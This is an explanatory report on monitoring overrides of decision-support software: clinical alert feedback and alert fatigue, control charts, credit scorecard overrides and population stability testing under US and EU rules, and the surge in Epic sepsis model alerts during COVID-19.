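*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of daily review at two hospital groups, Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Between January 2019 and June 2022, clinicians there left 623,270 override comments, on 1.8% of alerts at Mass General Brigham and 0.9% at Vanderbilt. Each alert also had smiling, neutral and frowning faces that users could click to send feedback straight to the support team. The team received only 2,639 written comments this way, but it received them immediately, whereas the override comments came in the next day's email.

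This speed helped when staff made a mistake with an alert about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants that can interact with anaesthetics. Someone had changed the rule to apply to every adult so that they could take a screenshot for the instructions, and the change accidentally went live. Complaints came within minutes of the clinics opening. The team fixed the rule within four hours, by which time the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. It now appears in one or two encounters a day.

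A single override comment revealed a gap in a hospital's list of beta blockers. An alert warned anaesthetists that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, and one user replied that the patient had received one. The list lacked carvedilol, the same drug that an earlier Partners rule had failed to recognise. Adding it cut the number of alerts by 97%.

Most comments are less useful. When Rubins and colleagues classified 200 randomly chosen pieces of feedback, half of them override comments, 19% reported an alert that should not have appeared and 14% came from someone who should not have received the alert. Another 22% only explained a clinical exception. Some users typed their passwords into the box by mistake, so the team had to build a filter to remove the passwords. Others wrote messages for colleagues, such as a note that a patient's implant was safe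 for an MRI scan, which the scanning staff never saw.

Mass General Brigham's team spends about an hour each working day reviewing override comments, plus half an hour on closer checks. Based on the study's dates, the team reviews roughly 440 comments in that hour, or about eight seconds each, though the paper also gives the period as 30 months, which would leave even less time per comment. Other hospitals may have few useful comments to read. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that users at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia entered free text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and that 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

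Language models could take over some of the reading. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4 summarise a year of Vanderbilt's comments on eight alerts, while two physicians independently summarised the same comments. Five experts then rated all 24 summaries for clarity, completeness, accuracy and usefulness. GPT-4 wrote five of the eight best-rated summaries, and its summaries scored significantly higher for completeness and usefulness. Newer models would probably do better. However, the experts rated only the quality of the summaries, so the study doesn't show whether a hospital that relied on them would find more faulty rules. A good summary of hundreds of comments might leave out a detail like the carvedilol comment.

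Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, propose inferring the reason for an override from patterns in clinicians' behaviour, without reading comments. They distinguish five reasons:

- the clinician knows something that is not in the record;
- the clinician has the same information and disagrees;
- the clinician agrees but lacks the time or staff to act now;
- a local protocol requires something else;
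- the clinician lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation.

The last of these is easy to mistake for disagreement. Suppose software recommends a heart-failure drug and 35 of 50 primary-care doctors override it because they have never prescribed it. A system that treated overrides as votes against the drug would stop recommending a good treatment. Singh and colleagues therefore make the weight of each override depend on the clinician's estimated skill κ, a number from 0 to 1:

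P(clinician prefers the alternative) = σ((β₀ + β₁ × κ) × (value of alternative − value of recommendation))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. With β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 3 and an alternative that is better by one unit, the least skilled clinician prefers it 62% of the time and the most skilled 97%. A skilled clinician's choice is therefore much stronger evidence about which option is better. The proposal comes from work at Altitude, a company that is still validating it. Its success depends largely on whether the software can estimate skill separately from disagreement, since it observes only the clinicians' choices and the patients' later health.

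### Whether the overrides were right

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when a clinician prescribes a drug. Average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In studies where reviewers checked overrides against patients' records and guidelines, the share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

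Two of these studies differ sharply. One covered dose alerts in intensive care, where clinicians overrode 93% of alerts and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. The other covered alerts to adjust doses for outpatients with poor kidney function, where the figures were 78.2% and 29.4%. Per 1,000 alerts, this gives:

| | Dose alerts in intensive care | Kidney-related alerts for outpatients |
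|---|---|---|
| Appropriate overrides | 826 | 230 |
| Inappropriate overrides | 104 | 552 |
| Accepted alerts | 70 | 218 |

The alerts with the lower override rate had five times as many inappropriate overrides. In the equation for the override rate, appropriate overrides are wrong alerts that the clinician caught, and inappropriate ones are needless overrides. For safety warnings, a needless override is more serious than the term suggests, because the clinician has dismissed a correct warning. To calculate the error rate as well, reviewers would have to check the alerts that clinicians accepted.

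Some of the contrast may come from the reviewers, since each study set its own criteria for an appropriate override. For drug interaction alerts, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but this only means that they applied the same criteria consistently.

Doctors can also override an alert because they want to decide later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examines an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, they chose one of three reasons: they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. In many of these cases, they may have agreed with the advice and acted on it afterwards, but the override rate counts them all as rejections.

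### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who receive many alerts to respond to fewer of them. Hospitals often blame it for high override rates. It may arise because people have too much to process at once, or because they gradually get used to an alert and stop noticing it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations with the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 1.3 million reminders, for instance about vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

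For each additional reminder clinicians received per visit, their acceptance rate was 30% lower. For example, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four and about 10% at five, so the override rate would rise from 80% to about 90%. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient rose by five percentage points.

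The number of patients or visits per year made no difference. This is limited evidence about heavy caseloads, because an annual total doesn't show whether the clinician had 20 minutes or five for a particular patient. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure, which *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) lists among the causes of alert fatigue, based on interviews with hospital staff.

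They also found little sign that clinicians get used to alerts. Only one of six new reminders had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and its acceptance may have fallen because many patients have already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out the effect.

A much larger study from Seoul did find a change over time. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, analysed 2.7 million drug alerts shown to 993 doctors over the first 18 months of a new record system. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the prescription and did not interrupt the doctor. An alert counted as overridden if the doctor left the prescription unchanged. Overall, doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts.

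To find out when the trend changed, Cha and colleagues fitted two straight lines that meet at an unknown month τ:

override rate in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *d* × max(0, *t* − τ)

Before month τ, the last term is zero and the rate changes by *b* a month. After that, the rate changes by *b* + *d* a month. The software finds the value of τ at which the lines fit the data best, so nobody has to know the date of the change in advance. The best fit had a change at month 12, with *d* = 0.017, apparently an extra 1.7 percentage points a month. On average, a doctor's override rate was 4.9 points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The increase was larger among trainees than senior doctors, and larger among doctors who received many alerts.

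Cha and colleagues suggest that after a year doctors knew the system well and were also tired of it. Alternatively, the alerts may have become less useful, since their number rose at about the same time and the supplier updated the underlying drug database every month. Eighteen months of data is also too little to separate a lasting change from a seasonal one. Because the system did not record reasons for overrides, the study cannot show whether doctors were rejecting more bad alerts or ignoring more good ones.

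### Control charts for an override rate

Cha and colleagues looked for the change afterwards, with all 18 months in hand. To monitor an override rate as it develops, a hospital can use a control chart, as with alert counts, but the normal range has to take account of the number of cases. If the usual override rate is *p* and the period has *n* recommendations, the limits are:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

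The square root is the standard deviation of the observed rate if each recommendation is overridden independently with the same probability *p*. For a usual rate of 10% and 100 cases, it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, so the limits are 1% and 19%. For 10,000 cases, it is 0.003, so the limits are 9.1% and 10.9%.

A rise in the override rate from 10% to 12% therefore goes unnoticed in a clinic with 100 cases a week but triggers a warning in a hospital with 10,000. When volume jumps, the hospital has to recalculate the limits. If a clinic goes from 100 cases a week to 400, the correct limits narrow to 5.5% and 14.5%. Under the old limits, a rate of 16% would look normal, although it is four standard deviations above the usual rate. At very high volumes, the chart has the opposite problem and gives warnings about changes too small to matter.

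More data doesn't help much if opposite changes cancel out, as in the earlier flu wave example. A chart would need about 34,000 recommendations in one period for that fall from 10.5% to 10% to cross the lower limit.

The formula also assumes that overrides are independent, but they cluster by user. In the emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, residents (doctors in training) overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. In the New York study by Ancker and colleagues, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning.

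Suppose two doctors share 10,000 alerts equally. One overrides 2% and the other 18%, so the overall rate is 10%. The next month the first doctor takes some leave and the second handles three-quarters of the alerts. The overall rate rises to 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 18% = 14%, far above the limit of 10.9%, although neither doctor's own rate has changed.

With more doctors the effect is smaller but still important. If each doctor receives *m* alerts, a standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where ρ measures how similar a single doctor's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than those of different doctors and 1 if each doctor always does the same thing. For 100 doctors with 100 alerts each and a modest ρ of 0.05, the variance is 5.95 times as large and the standard deviation 2.4 times. The limits widen from 9.1% and 10.9% to about 7.8% and 12.2%. This correction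 suits a staff that changes from one period to the next. If the same doctors received the same share of the alerts every month, lasting differences between them would not change the overall rate.

Alerts also cluster by patient. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers 101,492 allergy alerts for 9,111 patients, an average of 11 per patient. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts. A clinician who has dismissed an alert once will probably dismiss it again, so repeated overrides of the same alert for the same patient are closer to one decision than to several separate ones. In the New York data, clinicians had an 87.9% chance of overriding a later reminder in a series if they had overridden the first, and a 51.9% chance if they had accepted it.

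A hospital can deal with much of this by calculating the limits from how much the rate varied in past months and keeping separate charts for nurses, trainees and senior doctors.

A new alert has no past dismissal rate for comparison. *Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) describes one that appeared 1,866 times in five days. Clinicians dismissed it 91% of the time and complained that it disrupted their work, and the hospital removed it within ten days. The dismissal rate alone would hardly have justified removing it, since clinicians dismiss many established drug alerts just as often.

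### The Mayo Clinic's procedure

At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues combined override data with alert counts and interviews in a three-stage procedure: screen, identify and correct. In the first stage, the team listed the alerts that interrupt hospital staff and decided which to include, leaving out warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

In the second stage they sorted the alerts by number of overrides and plotted each one over time, once for the whole organisation and once by hospital, department and type of user. Both methods showed the same trends, but the second also showed where the problem was and whom it affected. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides: the eight with stable counts mentioned earlier and three that had risen sharply. The average override rate was almost the same in both groups (95.0% and 95.3%), so the team could not have used it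 to identify which alerts had changed. It did distinguish all eleven from the rest, which averaged 74.9%.

The team then showed the graphs to a panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff, who could discuss all the leading alerts in one meeting. The panel attributed four of the eight stable alerts to regulation. These alerts remind nurses to complete assessments or paperwork that the hospital must have, so the hospital cannot switch them off just because staff override them. Three others had design problems, and the last appeared before another member of staff had finished an earlier step.

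One of the three rising alerts was the warning about mismatched isolation precautions. The panel did not recognise it, so the team turned to interviews. In the third stage, the team recommended that the alert go only to infection-control administrators and no longer interrupt nurses. Al Wahsh and colleagues describe the result as an improvement but give no alert counts or override rates after the change. Overrides would fall once nurses stopped receiving the alert, even if isolation did not improve, so a useful follow-up would check whether more patients were in the right kind of isolation.

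## Credit scoring in banks

Banks can check some overrides more easily than medical providers can, because someone usually has to read the patient's record to find out whether a clinician was right to override an alert. If a loan officer lends to someone the software would have refused, the customer's payments eventually show whether it was a good decision. But if the officer refuses someone the software would have accepted, there are no payments, so the bank doesn't learn whether the refusal was right.

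### How a scorecard works

A credit scorecard is a statistical model that gives an applicant points for facts such as income, housing and past repayments, and adds them up. On most scorecards a higher total means a lower risk of default. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe how banks usually build one. The bank takes records of past customers and notes which of them defaulted, which usually means missing three payments within 12 months. It then divides each characteristic into groups and calculates a "weight of evidence" for each group:

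weight of evidence = ln(share of good customers in the group / share of defaulters in the group)

Suppose 500 of 10,000 past customers defaulted. Of the 4,000 who rented their homes, 300 defaulted, so renters make up 60% of the defaulters but 39% of the 9,500 customers who did not default. Their weight of evidence is ln(0.39 / 0.60), or −0.43. For homeowners it is +0.42. The bank then uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to determine how much housing should count alongside the other characteristics, and converts the results into points.

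The cut-off is the score below which the bank does not normally lend. Suppose a good customer earns the bank $100 and a defaulter costs it $1,900. Lending is profitable on average if the probability of default is below 100 / (100 + 1,900), or 5%, so the bank would set its cut-off at the score that corresponds to 5%. Some banks also define a band of scores within which an employee reviews each application, according to *Scoring and Modeling*, a 2007 chapter for bank examiners by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US regulator.

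### Overrides in both directions

A low-side override approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override declines one who scored above it. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* defines a separate rate for each, calculated as the number of overrides divided by the number of applicants on that side of the cut-off.

A combined override rate can hide a large change in risk. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 applicants score above the cut-off and 3,000 below, and loan officers override 5% of each group. They reject 350 applicants above the cut-off (high-side overrides) and accept 150 below it (low-side overrides). The next year the officers are more generous, so the high-side rate falls to 2% and the low-side rate rises to 12%. With the same applicant numbers, that makes 140 high-side and 360 low-side overrides. The total is 500 in both years,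 but in the second year the bank accepts 210 more applicants who scored below the cut-off.

The FDIC also distinguishes three common reasons for overrides. An informational override uses information that isn't in the scorecard, such as proof that an applicant's missed payments were a bank's mistake. A policy override applies a special bank rule, such as declining anyone with a recent bankruptcy. An intuitional override is based on the loan officer's own judgement.

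A bank marks each exceptional loan with a code and later compares its performance with that of ordinary loans to find out which kinds of exception work. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether staff remove or change these codes, because that can spoil the comparison. If staff removed the code from every exceptional loan whose customer had paid on time for six months, exceptional loans as a group would look much worse than they were.

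Here is an invented comparison after 12 months:

| Loans | Number | Default rate predicted from the score | Defaults | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, just above the cut-off | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 4% |
| Low-side, informational | 200 | 10% | 8 | 4% |
| Low-side, intuitional | 200 | 10% | 24 | 12% |

The informational overrides succeeded. At the predicted 10% default rate, the bank would have expected 20 defaults among these customers, with a standard deviation of 4.2, so eight is unlikely to be luck. The officers evidently had useful information, which the bank should consider adding to the scorecard. Customers approved through intuitional overrides defaulted about as often as the scorecard predicted, and these overrides lost money because the default rate was well above 5%. A bank that combined the two kinds would find an average default rate of 8% and might wrongly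 stop both.

The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off. It accepts a temporary rise in overrides when a bank introduces a new scorecard that staff don't yet trust. It also treats a complete lack of exceptions as a possible warning sign, because the bank's lending policy may be too vague for any loan to violate it.

### The population stability index

The label delay in this example is a year, and longer for some scores. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the next 24 months. In the meantime banks check whether current applicants resemble those on whom they built the scorecard. The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates:

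PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*)

Here *e* is the expected share of applicants in a band, taken from the data used to build the scorecard, *a* is the actual share now, and Σ means the sum over all bands. Suppose four bands each held 25% of applicants at the start and now hold 40, 30, 20 and 10%, from the riskiest band to the safest.

| Band | *e* | *a* | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* / *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
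| Riskiest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Safest | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | | 0.228 |

The two factors always have the same sign, so the bands' contributions cannot cancel each other out. The shares of the safest and riskiest bands both changed by 15 points, but the safest band contributes 60% of the total because its fall from 25% to 10% is a larger proportional change. If a band becomes empty, the PSI is infinite.

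The usual rule is that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one, so the example counts as a small change. But if customers in the four bands default at rates of 12, 6, 3 and 1%, the average default rate for all applicants has risen by a third, from 5.5% at the start to 7.3% now.

The PSI also doesn't show the direction of a change. If the shares had moved to 10, 20, 30 and 40% instead, the PSI would again be 0.228, although the average default rate would have fallen to 3.7%. A bank therefore has to check which bands grew and which shrank before it decides what to do.

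### Why the usual thresholds are unreliable

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, points out that banks use these thresholds without considering the rates of false alarms and missed changes, both of which depend on the number of applicants.

When *a* is close to *e*, ln(*a* / *e*) is approximately (*a* − *e*) / *e*, so the PSI is approximately Σ (*a* − *e*)² / *e*. Multiplying this by the number of applicants gives Pearson's chi-square statistic, a standard measure of how far counts differ from those expected. The distribution of that statistic under chance is well known, so one can calculate how large a PSI to expect when the population hasn't changed. The table gives the results for ten bands, assuming that the bank built the scorecard on a much larger sample.

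| Applicants now | Average PSI by chance | Value that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0017 |

With 100 applicants a month, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in more than a third of months without any real change. With 10,000, chance would almost never raise it above 0.002, so a bank that waits for 0.1 ignores much evidence of real change. Using more bands also raises the PSI that chance can produce. Du Pisanie and Visagie illustrate both effects in *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, using sample sizes realistic for South African lenders. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) concludes that the usual approach signals a need for a new scorecard too often in small samples and not often enough in large ones.

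A large bank would miss some changes that matter. If the shares in the four bands from the earlier example had moved to 32, 27, 23 and 18%, the PSI would be only 0.04, but the average default rate would rise from 5.5% to 6.3%. That is about 80 extra defaults if the bank lent to 10,000 such people.

Replacing the thresholds with an ordinary significance test causes a different problem, because banks score so many people that almost any difference is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that a South African bank can easily score over 10,000 applicants a month for one product, and that a large institution may re-score millions of existing customers. They give the example of 100,000 customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The change is significant in a standard test, with a p-value of 0.15%, but no bank would rebuild a scorecard because of it.

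They suggest two measures of how large a change is. One, the overlap, adds up the smaller of *a* and *e* for each band. In the original example this is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%, which means that a fifth of applicants would have to change bands to restore the old distribution. It is much easier to explain to a manager than a PSI of 0.228. The other is a weighted average of effect sizes:

Σ *e* × |*a* − *e*| / √(*e* × (1 − *e*))

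Du Pisanie and colleagues propose treating values above 0.1 as important. The original example scores 0.23 and the milder one 0.104, so this measure would flag both. By the PSI, the first is a small change and the second is no substantial change. However, the 0.1 threshold comes from simulated data, and neither measure accounts for chance in small samples.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* accounts for both the size of a shift and chance variation. It starts from Pearson's chi-square statistic and lets the bank specify how large a shift it will tolerate. The limit for a warning depends on that tolerance, the number of applicants and the number of bands. This seems the most sensible approach, since the bank has to decide what size of change would matter before it looks at the data. A bank that wants to keep the PSI can at least use simulation to set a limit that allows for chance. It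 draws the month's number of applicants at random from the original shares in each band, calculates the PSI, repeats this many times and uses the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

### When the PSI and the default rate disagree

The population stability index (PSI) doesn't use data on defaults, so it can only detect a change in who applies. The FDIC overstates what the PSI measures when it describes it as a way to measure erosion in a scorecard's predictive power.

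A scorecard can still work well when its PSI is high. Suppose an advertising campaign attracts riskier applicants and the shares in the four bands move to 40, 30, 20 and 10%, but customers in each band default exactly as often as predicted. The bank will decline more people, but the scorecard works as well as before.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a more harmful case. A scorecard gives a worse score to anyone with more than two credit enquiries in the past two months. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing, which adds one enquiry to everybody's record. The PSI rises although nobody has become more likely to default. They treat this as a change that doesn't affect the model's accuracy, but the bank would now decline some applicants whose risk hasn't changed. The appropriate response is to correct the enquiry count. Calculating a PSI for each characteristic, as well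 as for the total score, would show that the enquiry count had shifted.

It is more dangerous when risk rises but the PSI does not. If a recession doubles the default rate in every band and the same kinds of people keep applying, the PSI stays at zero. The bank will not see this change, called concept drift, until customers miss payments. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that a debt-collection scorecard can look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make it harder for people to pay. The FDIC adds that people short of money may pay their secured debts first and their credit cards last, which a scorecard built in good years cannot predict.

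Credit records can also stop reflecting hardship. In March 2020, the US CARES Act required lenders that granted payment relief to keep reporting a borrower as current if she had been current before the relief and kept to the new terms. A borrower who lost her job could therefore keep the same payment record, and a scorecard that relied on it would have given her much the same score as before.

Once outcomes arrive, the bank needs to check both the ranking of its score bands and their calibration. The FDIC's simple test of ranking is whether delinquency rises from the safest band to the riskiest. In the recession example, the rates would go from 1, 3, 6 and 12% to 2, 6, 12 and 24%, and the scorecard would pass because the order is unchanged. To check calibration, the bank has to compare each band's actual rate with the predicted one. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which one customer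 in 20 should default and five in 20 do.

The bank could respond by raising the cut-off, which the FDIC calls one of the most common and often the easiest adjustments. If every band's default rate has doubled, the bank can keep the risk at the cut-off at 5% by moving it to the score that used to correspond to 2.5%. Raising the cut-off is quick and keeps the existing scorecard, but it only works while the scorecard still ranks applicants correctly.

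### Outcomes exist only for approved applicants

The bank sees repayments only from people to whom it lent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which cases will ever have an outcome label. People who override the scorecard therefore also choose part of the data that the bank will later use to judge it.

Suppose 1,000 applicants score just below the cut-off, and 100 of them (10%) would default if they all got loans. Loan officers have extra information about 200 of them and approve those 200, of whom 10 (5%) default. This 5% rate applies only to people the officers chose, but an analyst who looks only at the scores and outcomes might conclude that the scorecard is too strict and lower the cut-off. The bank would then lend to people like the other 800, of whom 90 (about 11%) would default.

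The same thing happens above the cut-off. Suppose 40 of 1,000 applicants there would default. Officers decline 100, including 20 of the future defaulters, so the bank observes 20 defaults among 900 loans, or 2.2%. The next year 2,000 similar people apply, and the officers, who no longer have time to check, approve them all. Eighty default, or 4%. The default rate has nearly doubled because the officers stopped screening out risky applicants, but the bank could mistake this for a decline in the scorecard, even though neither the scorecard nor the applicants' risk has changed.

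To distinguish these explanations, the bank has to keep a record of every application, including those it declines, with the score, the software's recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for that decision. Even then it cannot calculate the catch rate directly. In this example the officers caught half of the wrong approvals, but the bank cannot know this because it cannot tell which of the 100 people they declined would have defaulted and which 80 would have repaid.

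Banks often use reject inference to estimate how declined applicants would have behaved. The FDIC describes it as a normal part of building a scorecard, and a typical development sample contains at least 1,000 good customers, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. The accuracy of the estimate depends on its assumptions, the simplest of which is that declined applicants default as often as approved ones with the same score. In the below-cut-off example, that assumption would put the default rate of the 800 applicants at 5% when it was really 11%.

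A more reliable method is to approve a small random sample of the people just below the cut-off. The FDIC considers it too expensive to lend to people the bank would otherwise reject just to improve a model. With the figures used here, 200 such loans would bring in $18,000 from good customers and lose $38,000 on defaulters, a net cost of $20,000. They would allow the bank to estimate the default rate to within about four percentage points. The cost doesn't seem prohibitive for a large lender, though the 20 people who default would also be harmed. It rises quickly further below the cut-off, so the method suits decisions about moving the cut-off slightly.

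### What US regulators expect

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of models, which the Federal Reserve published as letter SR 11-7. The two agencies asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to analyse overrides as part of ongoing monitoring. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the same guidance in 2017.

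The regulators treated overrides as a sign that a model has limitations or isn't performing as intended in some respect. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. The regulators considered a high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model's results, to be often a sign that the model needed revision.

The results of overrides are much better evidence than their rate, since a high rate may only mean that officers trust their intuition too much. But a bank can compare results directly only for low-side overrides, because applicants refused through high-side overrides have no loan to repay. The guidance also recommended evaluating models over shorter periods when the final outcome takes a long time to appear. A lender could, for instance, count payments missed in the first three months.

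On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced this guidance, as the Federal Reserve announced in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps ongoing monitoring and the comparison of predictions with outcomes. It has no passage on overrides, although it mentions user feedback as a way to improve models. The frequency of monitoring can depend on the model and its importance. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models.

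The new guidance covers statistical scorecards but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC (2026) published a framework for those systems in the autumn, for use by its examiners. It covers credit decisions among other uses and includes human oversight and performance monitoring. A bank that combines an ordinary scorecard with a language model that summarises applications would need to consult both documents. The framework uses the US administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.

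The withdrawn 2011 passage is still the more useful advice for a lender that wants to monitor overrides. US regulators no longer explicitly recommend the practice, but they haven't advised against it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats software as high-risk if it evaluates people's creditworthiness, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. The Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A bank that builds its own scorecard can have both sets of duties.

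Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and inform the provider if they identify a serious risk. Banks can meet this monitoring duty by following the governance rules in EU financial services law.

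Article 72 makes the provider responsible for post-market monitoring. The provider must systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers supply. If a bank bought its scorecard, the bank would have most of the relevant data, so the provider could hardly detect concept drift unless the bank shared its customers' repayment records.

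None of these articles prescribes a PSI threshold or an acceptable override rate. A bank could let its loan officers reverse any scorecard decision and still not know whether the reversals do any good. To find out, it would have to compare overridden and ordinary loans as part of its own monitoring plan.

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this kind of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Lenders should check the Act's current consolidated text for the date that applies.

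## A sepsis warning model during COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, have many other causes. Hundreds of hospitals therefore use software that keeps checking patients' records and warns staff when sepsis seems likely.

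When COVID-19 reached the United States in 2020, one of these systems began to issue far more alerts, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. The hospitals could count the extra alerts, but the count did not show whether the alerts were correct. Outcomes are also harder to interpret here than in lending, where a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A hospital learns what happened to each patient, but treatment may have changed the result.

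### What the model showed to staff

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The original version was a logistic regression model that gave every patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score was meant to be the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours, the physician Karandeep Singh explained in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a news release from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Michigan's hospital alerted staff when an inpatient's score reached 6, and many other hospitals used a threshold of 5 or 6.

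A threshold this low produces many false alarms by design. If the scores were perfectly calibrated, 94 of every 100 patients with a score of exactly 6 would not develop sepsis in the next six hours. A hospital might accept this because a nurse can check a patient in minutes and a missed case can be fatal, but the alarms only help if nurses have time to check.

### More alerts from fewer patients

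Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the data by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted a score of 6 or higher as an alert, at most once per patient per day. The table gives daily averages for selected weeks, with all 24 hospitals combined.

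| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. The average hospital went from about 40 alerts a day to 57.

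Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues consider this enough to explain why a higher share of patients had alerts. It can't explain why the number of alerts rose, because having fewer healthy patients doesn't create alerts. It can't fully explain the share either. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come to only 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The other alerts must have come from new patients who were sicker than usual, or from the model responding differently to COVID-19.

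The share of patients with an alert would also have given an earlier warning than the count. The hospitals could have used control charts with limits three standard deviations from the average of the eight weeks before the first case. The share would then have crossed its upper limit of 10.3% in the week that began seven days after the first case. The number of alerts would have crossed its limit of 1,047 two weeks later, because the falling number of patients kept the count down. Eight weeks is a short baseline, and a single hospital's figures would vary more, but dividing the alert count by the number of patients takes almost no work.

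The share of scores that reach the alert threshold can rise even when the kind of patient stays the same. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospital stays, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay reached the threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. A hospital that admits and discharges patients faster will therefore have more alerts per occupied bed. Separate charts for new arrivals and for patients already on the wards would show this effect.

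### Michigan pauses its alerts

Nurses at the University of Michigan reported more sepsis alerts than they could manage, so the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Users' complaints had also prompted the response to the alert surges at the Brigham. Wong and colleagues later counted the Michigan alerts, partly to check whether the volume matched the nurses' reports, and it did.

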